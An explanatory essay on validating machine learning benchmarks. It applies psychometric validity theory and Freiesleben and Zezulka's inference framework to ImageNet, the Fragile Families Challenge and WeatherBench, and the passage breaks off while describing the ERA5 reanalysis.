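# Validating machine learning benchmarks: inferential frameworks, weather forecasting and complex constructs

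## What a benchmark score measures and what people infer from it

A machine learning benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Developers run their models on the same tasks, a fixed rule turns the answers into scores, and a public table ranks the models. People then take a score as evidence of more than performance on those tasks, for example that a weather model will forecast well next winter, or that a language model (a program that produces text, like the ones behind chatbots) can reason. Validation means finding out whether evidence and theory support that broader interpretation. Psychologists have argued about how to validate tests of people since at least the 1950s, and since 2025 several research groups have applied their methods to machine learning.

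### The four parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict. A learning problem defines what the model has to predict. A standard dataset has one part for training models and another for evaluating them. A metric scores the predictions, and a leaderboard ranks the models by score. The paper's example is MNIST, a 1998 benchmark in which a model has to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. Current methods get about 99.87% of the images right, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

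The arithmetic is simple. For each item in the evaluation set, the metric compares the model's prediction with the recorded answer and gives a number for the size of the mistake. The score is the average of those numbers, the "empirical error":

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D_e$ is the evaluation set, $x_i$ is the input of one item, $y_i$ is its recorded answer and $\ell$ is the metric. For MNIST, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so an accuracy of 99.87% means 13 mistakes per 10,000 images.

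A ranking holds only for one metric on one dataset. For example, a weather model that misses the temperature by 1, 0 and 2 degrees on three days has an average error of 1 degree, the same as a model that misses by 1 degree every day. But if the metric squares each error before averaging, as many forecast metrics do, the first model scores 5/3 and the second scores 1, so the second ranks higher although neither model's forecasts have changed.

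People usually care less about those three past days than about the expected error, the average mistake the model would make on new cases drawn from the same population. The score estimates this error well only under certain assumptions, such as that the evaluation items were not used to build the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from score to expected error as the first of five inferences, the last of which leads to decisions about how to use a model.

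In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research the US defence agency DARPA supported, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers failed to deliver on such ambitious promises, the government cut funding, and DARPA's staff had to work out whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s they responded with the Common Task Framework, which gave competitors a concrete problem and public training data, then scored them on data they had not seen.

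### Criteria and constructs

People can check a forecast of Thursday's temperature by reading a thermometer on Thursday. The temperature that day is a criterion, an outcome that people can observe directly. Reasoning ability has no such criterion. It is a construct, something people want a score to indicate but cannot observe directly. A model may solve a puzzle by reasoning or because the puzzle was in its training data, and it may fail because it misread the question.

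In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) drew this distinction for tests of people. When a study has a criterion, the investigator gives the test, measures the criterion independently and computes the correlation between them. An employer who tests how well applicants manipulate blocks cares whether the score predicts something about the job, not about the skill itself. Construct validation is necessary when people accept neither a criterion nor a complete set of tasks to sample from as an adequate definition of the quality being tested.

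Cronbach and Meehl use an imaginary test, X, to show what changes when a score is interpreted as a measure of a trait. Scores on X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If researchers claim only that X predicts sweating, they need only report that correlation and describe the experiment. Once they add that X measures proneness to anxiety, another explanation is possible, which is that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students take failure harder. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The substantial correlations fit the anxiety interpretation, and the negligible ones count against ambition. Researchers now call these two checks convergent and discriminant analysis.

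Temperature measurements were once hard to validate too. People first judged heat by touch, and a rising column of mercury doesn't resemble the sensation of heat. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people came to trust the thermometer. Its readings agreed roughly with touch, different observers read it alike, and quantities such as melting points were more regular when people measured with it. By the time the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, people trusted the thermometer more than touch. Forecasters today can rely on all of that work, but researchers who test language models for reasoning have no comparable instrument.

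Whether a criterion is enough also depends on the claim. Thermometer readings are enough to test the claim that a model will miss next year's temperatures by about a degree, but whether it is the right model for a flood agency also depends on what the agency does with the forecasts and the consequences of its mistakes.

### Two ways for a test to miss its construct

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service described two flaws that he thought every assessment has. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of its construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also depend on things outside the construct, which can make them too low or too high. For example, heavy reading demands make a test of subject knowledge too hard for poor readers, and a reading test built on a well-known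 text is too easy for anyone who already knows the text.

Both faults have close counterparts in machine learning. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems with short answers, which are marked right only if they match the stored answer exactly. Its creators offered it as a probe of the informal reasoning ability of language models. If the construct is reasoning in general, school maths leaves most of it out. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also point to other skills that affect the score, including reading comprehension and calculation. They note that performance drops significantly on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because some of the original items were in the training data, so that models, like the pupil who already knows the passage, had seen them before. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school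 maths questions, but that anyone who extends the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" needs to explain the connection more clearly.

Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what is being measured in a test of what American maths teachers call "mathematical power". People therefore have to define the construct before they can tell a fault in the test from a legitimate part of it.

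### Three accounts of validity

Most testing researchers now define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation or use of a score. By this definition, a test itself is neither valid nor invalid, and the same score can support one interpretation but not another. The definition leans towards one of three rival accounts of validity.

The nomological account, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, is the oldest. A construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a stated set of relations among constructs and observable measures that data can confirm or contradict. To gather evidence that a test measures the construct, researchers check whether its scores behave as the network predicts.

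The argument-based account treats validity as a property of the inferences people draw from scores. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, combined the separate types of validity in earlier textbooks into one, and in 1989 he defined validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, refined this into a procedure in which the tester states the assumptions that link a score to a conclusion and looks for evidence on each.

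Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed the causal account in *The Concept of Validity* as a simpler alternative to both. Under this account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Validity therefore depends on the test and the world, not on what anyone wants to conclude from the results.

Suppose a language model comes top of a reasoning benchmark. Under the nomological account, researchers would check whether models with high reasoning scores also do well on abilities that theory ties to reasoning, such as working memory. A follower of Kane would first ask what the reader means to conclude from the score, since "it will solve new puzzles of this sort" and "it can be trusted with legal work" rest on different assumptions. Borsboom would ask whether anything inside the model is a reasoning ability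 and whether it produces the scores. For a forecast of Thursday's temperature, the choice of account makes little practical difference, because under all three the forecast would be checked mainly against a thermometer reading.

### What benchmark developers do in practice

The Common Task Framework was for tightly defined tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation. The position paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how the field then used the same format to support claims about general ability. Its title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. He finds arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, and a last door marked "Everything Else" that opens onto the street.

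One of their two cases was ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that one of its founders later described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. The other was GLUE, a suite of English text tasks that its creators presented as a general evaluation of language understanding, along with its successor, SuperGLUE. According to Raji and colleagues, GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, collected 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward file formats. They did not base the choice on a theory of what understanding a language involves. Yet when Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

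Raji and colleagues argued that no fixed dataset, however large, can represent a general capability. They accepted benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks but recommended other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broad questions. Their evidence came from two famous cases, so it is unclear how common the problem is among the hundreds of benchmarks little known outside their subfields.

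Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for three of the conferences) at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522, after comparing its judgments with human ones on a sample of 50. Twenty-nine reviewers with matching expertise read the 522 papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They coded each paper on what the benchmark was supposed to measure (which they call the "phenomenon"), which tasks stood in for it, how the scoring worked and what the developers claimed.

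Reasoning was the target of 18.5% of the benchmarks. In 21.8% of the papers, the developers never defined the phenomenon they meant to measure. The other 78.2% gave a definition, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term has many competing definitions or no clear one. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely agreed definition. In 46.6% of the papers, developers gave no evidence that the benchmark measured its phenomenon. In 84.0%, they compared results without a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty, so a reader cannot tell whether a narrow lead is more than chance.

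Developers often chose tasks for convenience. They took all their items from easily available datasets in 12.3% of the papers, and some of their items in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with the AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, with which language models often make mistakes.

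These percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged .524, a moderate score on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a definition is "contested". The standard for "evidence" was also low, since developers only had to suggest that their design captured what users want better than earlier ones. Although 53.4% met this standard, probably fewer had a good argument. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review and everything since 2024.

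*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) repeats this criticism and goes further, calling many benchmarks largely useless and misleading because the evidence for their validity is missing. Bean's figures do not support this stronger claim, because a benchmark may still measure what its developers hoped even if they offered no argument that it does. But nobody has shown that such a benchmark does so, and leaderboard readers have to guess.

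### Where the contrast between narrow and complex constructs comes from

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (March 2026), Freiesleben observes that recent frameworks for validating benchmarks mostly follow the argument-based account, which he calls inferential. Some of them, he writes, "focus on narrower constructs, such as weather forecasting", while others build nomological networks into the argument to handle more complex constructs. He cites his own paper with Zezulka as an example of the first kind and a 2025 framework by Olawale Salaudeen and co-authors as an example of the second.

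"Weather forecasting" is a loose label for the first framework, because weather was only one of three cases in the 2025 preprint and a later version of the paper drops it. Both versions include ImageNet and the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka asked whether better scores mean progress on image classification in general. For the families contest, they asked whether the poor results of all 160 entries show that such outcomes are unpredictable. One of the contest's six outcomes was "grit", a psychological measure of perseverance that is as clear a construct as any in Cronbach and Meehl.

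The remark also conflates the breadth of a task with whether a record exists to check predictions against, and the two need not coincide. Image classification, for example, is far broader than recognizing handwritten digits. Tomorrow's temperature and a teenager's grade average can both be checked against a record, so by Cronbach and Meehl's standard neither needs construct validation as long as the claim is only about the recorded value. Reasoning is harder on both counts because it is broad and has no such record. Freiesleben acknowledges that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs like this typically need a nomological network to support them.

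## The argument-based position: a chain of inferences from score to conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka compress their position into one line of logic:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the conclusion drawn from it, and $A$ is everything else that has to be true for the conclusion to follow. Suppose a model mislabels 4% of the photographs in a test, and a journalist concludes that it mislabels 4% of all photographs. The conclusion follows only if, among other things, the test photographs resemble photographs in general and the recorded labels are right. Anyone who accepts the measurement but disputes the conclusion has to dispute something in $A$, so it helps to write $A$ down.

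Their procedure for doing so has four steps, which they take from Messick:

1. Define the intended inference, precisely enough to work out what it depends on.
2. Specify validity conditions that, together with the measurement, make the inference logically valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition. Benchmark results count, but so do other studies and theory from the field.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports.

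Step 4 matters a lot in practice because evidence for a condition is nearly always partial. Freiesleben and Zezulka respond by looking for a narrower conclusion that the evidence still supports, rather than discarding the benchmark.

### The five inferences

Working out conditions from scratch is hard, so Freiesleben and Zezulka supply conditions for five common inferences. The table gives the 2026 names alongside the types of validity they used in their October 2025 preprint.

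| Inference (2026) | Type of validity (2025) | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Internal | The model's error or rank on the test items is also its expected error or rank on new items from the same population | The model is independent of the evaluation data; the items are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | External | The model has the same error or rank on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about other metrics |
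| Conceptualization | Content | The model has that error or rank on the task in general, such as image classification | The learning problem captures the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | Auxiliary | The best score so far is about the best that anyone could get | The models are diverse enough, and the data plentiful enough, to approach the optimum; the data include all relevant features |
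| Decision | Consequential | People are justified in using the model for a given purpose | Kane's conditions: the decision achieves its aims, and its effects on different groups and on the wider system are acceptable |

Not every argument needs all five inferences. An engineer who only wants to know which of two methods does better on photographs like ImageNet's can stop at generalization. A claim about a hidden ability, such as reasoning, also needs a theorization inference, which rests on a theory of that ability.

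### From empirical error to expected error

A benchmark score is the empirical error, $\hat{R}(f)$. The expected error that it estimates is an average over the whole population from which the evaluation items came:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\big]$$

$X$ is a randomly drawn input, $Y$ is its correct answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible draws. Nobody can compute this number because nobody has the whole population.

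The generalization conditions connect the two. If developers finish the model before anyone draws the evaluation items, and every item comes from the same distribution, then the expected mistake on each item is $R(f)$. The average of the items then has the same expected value, so the score has no tendency to come out too high or too low. If the items are also independent of one another, the variance of the score shrinks as their number $n$ grows:

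$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{R}(f)\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mistake on a single item. For a model whose true accuracy is 75%, a test of 100 images will usually land within about 8.5 percentage points of the truth, and a test of 10,000 images within about 0.85.

Machine learning researchers often break the first of these conditions, the independence of model and evaluation data. Suppose 1,000 programs each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will probably get about 66 right and top the leaderboard. With 10,000 questions, the winner would get only about 51.6%, so a large test set reduces this error. Researchers who try many designs on the same test set and keep the best one inflate their scores in the same way, though less severely.

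Weaker conditions can also be enough, as Freiesleben and Zezulka accept in the 2026 version. Forecast errors on consecutive days are not independent, because the weather is similar. But the correlation fades as the days get further apart, so the average error still converges to the expected error, only more slowly. If each day's error correlates .8 with the day before, and the correlation decays at that rate, a year of daily forecasts estimates the expected error about as precisely as 41 independent ones. The items needn't come from a single distribution if the reader wants the average error over the mix of conditions they cover. Reusing a test set is also less harmful when competitors learn little from each attempt. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm that limits what competitors learn by publishing a new score only if it clearly beats the best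 one so far.

### ImageNet: step 1 and the problem of reuse

In the ImageNet contest, models sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The organizers took the images from the web and paid at least ten crowd workers per image to confirm what it showed. Between 2010 and 2015 the lowest error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and people treated that fall as a measure of progress in computer vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka start with the boldest interpretation of a model's score, that its error rate on ImageNet is its error rate on image classification generally.

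Generalization is in doubt because researchers tuned their models against the same images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much this had inflated the scores. They built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same source (Flickr), a similar range of upload dates and the same instructions to workers. When they ran old and new models on it, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed. The original leader came third on the new images, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner that started the neural network boom, ranked 64th on both sets.

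To find the cause, they split the change in error into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a model's errors on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are its expected errors on the populations behind them. $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is random sampling error, which on 10,000 images is about one point at most, far too small to explain the drop in accuracy. $L_S - L_D$ is the effect of tuning to the old images. Recent models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, although they should have lost the most if tuning were the cause, since they had more years of tuning behind them. AlexNet dropped 12.5 points and the best model 10.7, and in general each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 on the new one. That leaves $L_D - L_{D'}$, a difference between the two populations, as the likely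 explanation. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have raised every model's score on the old test set by the same amount, which their method would not detect.

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), a review of 107 survey papers, Liao, Taori and colleagues report that reuse has also led to little or no overfitting on MNIST, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle. Most of that evidence comes from classification, and they warn that overfitting may be worse on benchmarks where models predict a quantity.

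Recht and colleagues carefully matched new images to old ones, but the two populations still differed because the matching relied on a noisy measurement. They used "selection frequency", the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its class, with about ten workers per image. The old images had already passed ImageNet's filter, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr and were worse on the whole, so a high measured frequency was more often due to chance among the new images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this to tossing a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads, which then look the same as two-headed coins. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they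 corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, instead attribute the gap between the test sets to scoring that accepts only one label per image, when more of the new images show several objects. Across 315 models, the gap shrank substantially once they gave credit for every valid label. The two explanations probably overlap, because workers also disagree about cluttered photographs, so their contributions can't simply be added.

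This supports generalization fairly well, because if the new images were harder, ImageNet's original scores may be decent estimates of expected error on ImageNet's own population. But it also makes it harder to apply an error rate elsewhere. Recht and colleagues assembled two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates, again with correct labels, by requiring more agreement among workers. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on their main test set, 3.2 points below on one of the easier sets and 2.1 points above on the other. That spread is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst neural networks of the years after AlexNet.

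### ImageNet: other images and other labels

Extrapolation requires similar results on relevant alternatives to ImageNet. The most drastic alternative is *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible while keeping its size, 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. Salaudeen and Hardt excluded ImageNet's classes and labelled images by using software to match captions to dictionary definitions instead of asking people what the images showed, which made the labels much noisier. They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on the new dataset. They fixed in advance how much tuning each design would get, to avoid nudging the results towards the ranking they already knew.

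The nine designs finished in exactly the same order on the new images as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new images, this is strong evidence that ImageNet can be used to pick out good designs. Freiesleben and Zezulka need a slightly different claim, about the finished model that someone downloads. The nine designs also span a decade of rapid progress, and an order is easier to preserve when the gaps are wide. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, the error bars of the best designs overlapped.

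Trained models keep their ranking on many other datasets, but not their accuracy. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt re-created ImageNet by selecting images by caption alone, and found that models trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version. ImageNet's workers had looked at each picture before approving it, which favours pictures that Shirali and Hardt call "stereotypical, unnatural, and overly simple".

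The evidence in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) is less favourable. The study tested models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. On several of the six, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. Freiesleben and Zezulka do not cite this study, which casts doubt on using benchmark scores to infer rankings, as well as error rates, in practical use.

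The conceptualization step concerns whether ImageNet fairly represents image classification. Of its 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. The organizers wanted fine distinctions to make the contest harder, but hardly anyone uses "image classification" to mean a task with such a large share of dog breeds.

A bigger problem is that each image has one official label, even if it shows a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a phone. Freiesleben and Zezulka say about 20% of images have several plausible labels. They cite *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), but Anzaku and colleagues report that paper's estimate as 30%. The higher figure looks right. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the set of images on which most researchers report their scores, using seven trained annotators with help from AI models. They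 found that 33.3% of the images had several valid labels, 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

The contest's top-5 scoring rule was meant to help with this. A model makes five guesses and gets full credit if one of them is the official label. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule can produce odd results. If a picture of a dog sitting in a street is labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, although all five guesses are sensible.

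Correcting a benchmark's labels also changes how fast models appear to improve. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for ImageNet and found that gains on the original labels had become a weaker, though still significant, guide to gains on the corrected ones. By then, some models agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. A model that improves further on the original labels after that point is partly learning to reproduce their mistakes.

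### Why the conclusion shrinks to rankings

The evidence rules out reading 3.57% as the model's error rate on image classification in general. The figure depends on how the photographs were chosen and how the answers were marked, and small changes to either shift it by more than 3.57 percentage points. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit the inference to rankings. They argue that a model that beats another on ImageNet will tend to beat it on other image classification tasks too, and that a gain on ImageNet is evidence of a gain in image classification.

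Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can collapse while the order stays put. Suppose every model has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the images in a test follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A model's accuracy is then

$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, models with skills of 2 and 1 get 92% and 76% right. On a harder test with $\mu = 1$ they get 76% and 50%. Both accuracies have fallen a long way, but no choice of $\mu$ can put the weaker model ahead.

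They present this only as an illustration, and it depends mainly on the assumption that a single number describes how good a model is. If one model is better at dogs and another at satellite images, their ranking depends on the mix of images. That would fit what Fang and colleagues found. In another case, Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels raised the accuracy of conventional image classifiers by at most 1.2%, but that of multimodal language models (chatbots that also accept pictures) by 5 to 6%. Conventional classifiers learn from ImageNet's own training images and can pick up its labelling habits, while chatbots have less chance to do so. A ranking that includes both kinds of model therefore depends on whose labels the scorer uses. An earlier partial relabelling by the same group also changed some rankings.

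A ranking may be enough for a research field that wants to know which ideas to pursue. Hardt argues this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He writes that researchers put their test data on the internet, although according to statistical theory they should have kept it locked away. The practice still worked for about a decade because rankings turned out to be much more robust than scores.

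Hardt doesn't expect the luck to hold for language models. Their developers train them on much of the internet, so outsiders can't tell which models were trained on material close to the test, and a worse model may win because it had more of this preparation. He thinks fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before the test can correct for this. Language benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top of popular benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average place, and model A leads model B by beating it on two tasks out of three. If two weak models are then added that come last on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, A's places become 1, 1 and 4 and B's are 2, 2 and 1. B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

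A ranking is also no use to someone who needs to know how often a model will be wrong. Claims that models see better than people depend on the level of accuracy too. In 2020 Shankar and colleagues found that only the newest models matched the best of their five trained human labellers. On classes of objects rather than animals, people were still 4 points ahead on ImageNet and 10 points ahead on Recht and colleagues' version.

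### The Fragile Families Challenge: can a low score prove that something is unpredictable?

In the ImageNet case people wanted to conclude something about models. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 tempted them to conclude something about the world. Its data came from a study that had interviewed 4,242 families six times over 15 years and recorded 12,942 features. The six outcomes to predict included the 15-year-olds' school grades and whether their households had gone through material hardship. The organizers scored each set of predictions against the simplest possible guess, the average outcome in the training data:

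$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ is the training average. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and someone who always guesses the average gets about 0. The best scores among 160 submissions were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.23 means that the typical error was only about 12% smaller than that of someone who always guessed the average. For job loss, it was about 1.5% smaller.

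It is tempting to say that if 160 teams with all that data couldn't do better, nobody can. For squared error, it is possible to write out exactly what that leaves open. Let $X$ stand for the features in the survey and $Z$ for everything else that someone could have found out about the family in time. The expected error of any model $f$ is then the sum of three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y|X])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y|X,Z]-\mathbb{E}[Y|X])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y|X,Z])^2\big]$$

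The part with $f(X)$ is the model's shortfall against the Bayes-optimal prediction, the best possible prediction from the survey. The middle part is the error from not knowing $Z$. Only the part with $Y$ on its own is unpredictability in the sense that interests a sociologist. The contest measured the sum of all three, so the predictability inference requires evidence that the other two parts are small.

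We can't assume that either is small. The 160 submissions covered the methods of the day, which is some evidence that they were near the optimum, but the survey had about three features for every family, and with so little data even a good method may miss patterns that exist in the data. As for $Z$, the sociologist Ian Lundberg and his co-authors later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, mostly ones whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted, apparently thanks to a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the survey had never asked about. Some answers in the data were too coarse or plainly wrong. In other families, something important had happened after the survey, and this is the only one of these sources of error that a better survey could not remove.

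The families were also poorer than average, and adolescence is an unsettled time. Other researchers predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties and reached 0.53 on the same scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that people can predict many life outcomes better than chance, but probably not well, especially for young people in marginalized groups. They also conclude that simple models with a few variables often do about as well as complicated ones.

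Relying on rankings instead of scores was the right way to save the ImageNet inference, but it would not help here. When the organizers redrew the evaluation sample at random, the winner for grades changed more than half the time, so the ranking of the 160 entries means little. But all of them scored badly on every redraw, and the argument depends on those low scores.

### What changed between the preprint and the accepted version

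*Philosophy of Science* accepted the paper in August 2026, following an October 2025 preprint. The move from five types of validity to five inferences makes the vocabulary consistent with Kane's view of validity. "ImageNet has low external validity" sounds like a defect of ImageNet, whereas "the extrapolation from ImageNet to wildlife cameras fails" rejects one conclusion and leaves open that others drawn from the same scores are fine.

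In the preprint, a score justified a decision if the metric reflected the costs of mistakes to the decision-maker and the benchmark task resembled the real one. Freiesleben and Zezulka have replaced these conditions with Kane's, which concern what happens after the decision. For example, an employment office that uses a model to choose who gets a place on a training course could check the old conditions before the course began. Under Kane's, it also has to find out whether the people it chose got jobs, and whether some group of applicants kept missing out. Kane's conditions are more demanding and, for anything that affects people's lives, more plausible. They also mean that a benchmark score can never settle a decision by itself, since the evidence about consequences has to come from somewhere else.

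The preprint's main example of a decision was a full case study of WeatherBench, a forecasting benchmark. The accepted version reduces this case study to a short illustration, so the decision inference now has no worked case, while generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization have two each.

### How much the framework can settle

In the preprint, Freiesleben and Zezulka called their conditions for ImageNet "necessary and sufficient". In the accepted version, they claim only that such conditions are sufficient. The correction matters because, given $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, nothing follows about $I$ if $A$ is false. Researchers broke the independence condition on ImageNet for years, and the rankings still held. A critic who finds a broken condition has therefore shown only that this argument can't be used to support the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, or someone may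 have another argument for it.

Sufficient conditions are also easy to find if nobody restricts them, because anyone can make an inference valid by adding its conclusion to the assumptions. The extrapolation inference comes close to doing this. Its conclusion is that the model performs the same on other relevant benchmarks, and its main condition is that performance is robust across related problems. The step gets its content from the evidence people supply, such as results on the few alternatives they have tested and some reason to think that the untested ones are similar.

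The conclusion then depends on which alternatives are relevant, and the framework leaves that to judgment. ImageNet's rankings carry over perfectly to ImageNot, but often don't carry over to Fang and colleagues' six practical datasets. Liao and colleagues treat a task as an abstract description that many different datasets can stand for. They say that a task need not have a single true definition and that researchers still know little about how datasets relate to one another. Researchers may therefore be tempted to decide afterwards that the datasets where the ranking didn't hold weren't really image classification. They can avoid this by naming the relevant alternatives before testing them, although the four steps don't include this requirement.

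Even a reader with good judgment often can't check the conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that most people who use a benchmark had no say in its classes, sampling or labelling. They ask the makers to document those choices and stay in touch with users. That would help, but ImageNet's history suggests that a lack of information isn't the main obstacle. Several teams have published corrected labels since 2020, yet Volkov and colleagues report that researchers still mostly score their models against the 2012 labels.

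## Weather forecasting under the argument-based framework

In their October 2025 preprint, Freiesleben and Zezulka applied the decision inference by asking whether a weather model's rank on the WeatherBench leaderboard shows that someone should use the model, for example to plan an electricity supply. They concluded that it doesn't. They judged generalization and conceptualization well supported and extrapolation unclear, and found that the decision depends heavily on what the user needs the forecast for.

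### WeatherBench and the ERA5 reanalysis

Weather services traditionally estimate the current state of the atmosphere on a grid, then use physical models based on the equations of fluid flow to compute how it will develop. A machine learning model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state tends to lead to the next. The first groups to try this each used their own data and scores, so their results were hard to compare. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) supplied a common dataset, fixed test years and a simple metric.

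The data come from ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Instruments don't cover the whole globe, so ECMWF fills the gaps with a physical model. For each 12-hour window, it adjusts a short forecast to fit the available observations. This gives hourly estimates of the weather at points about 30 km apart.

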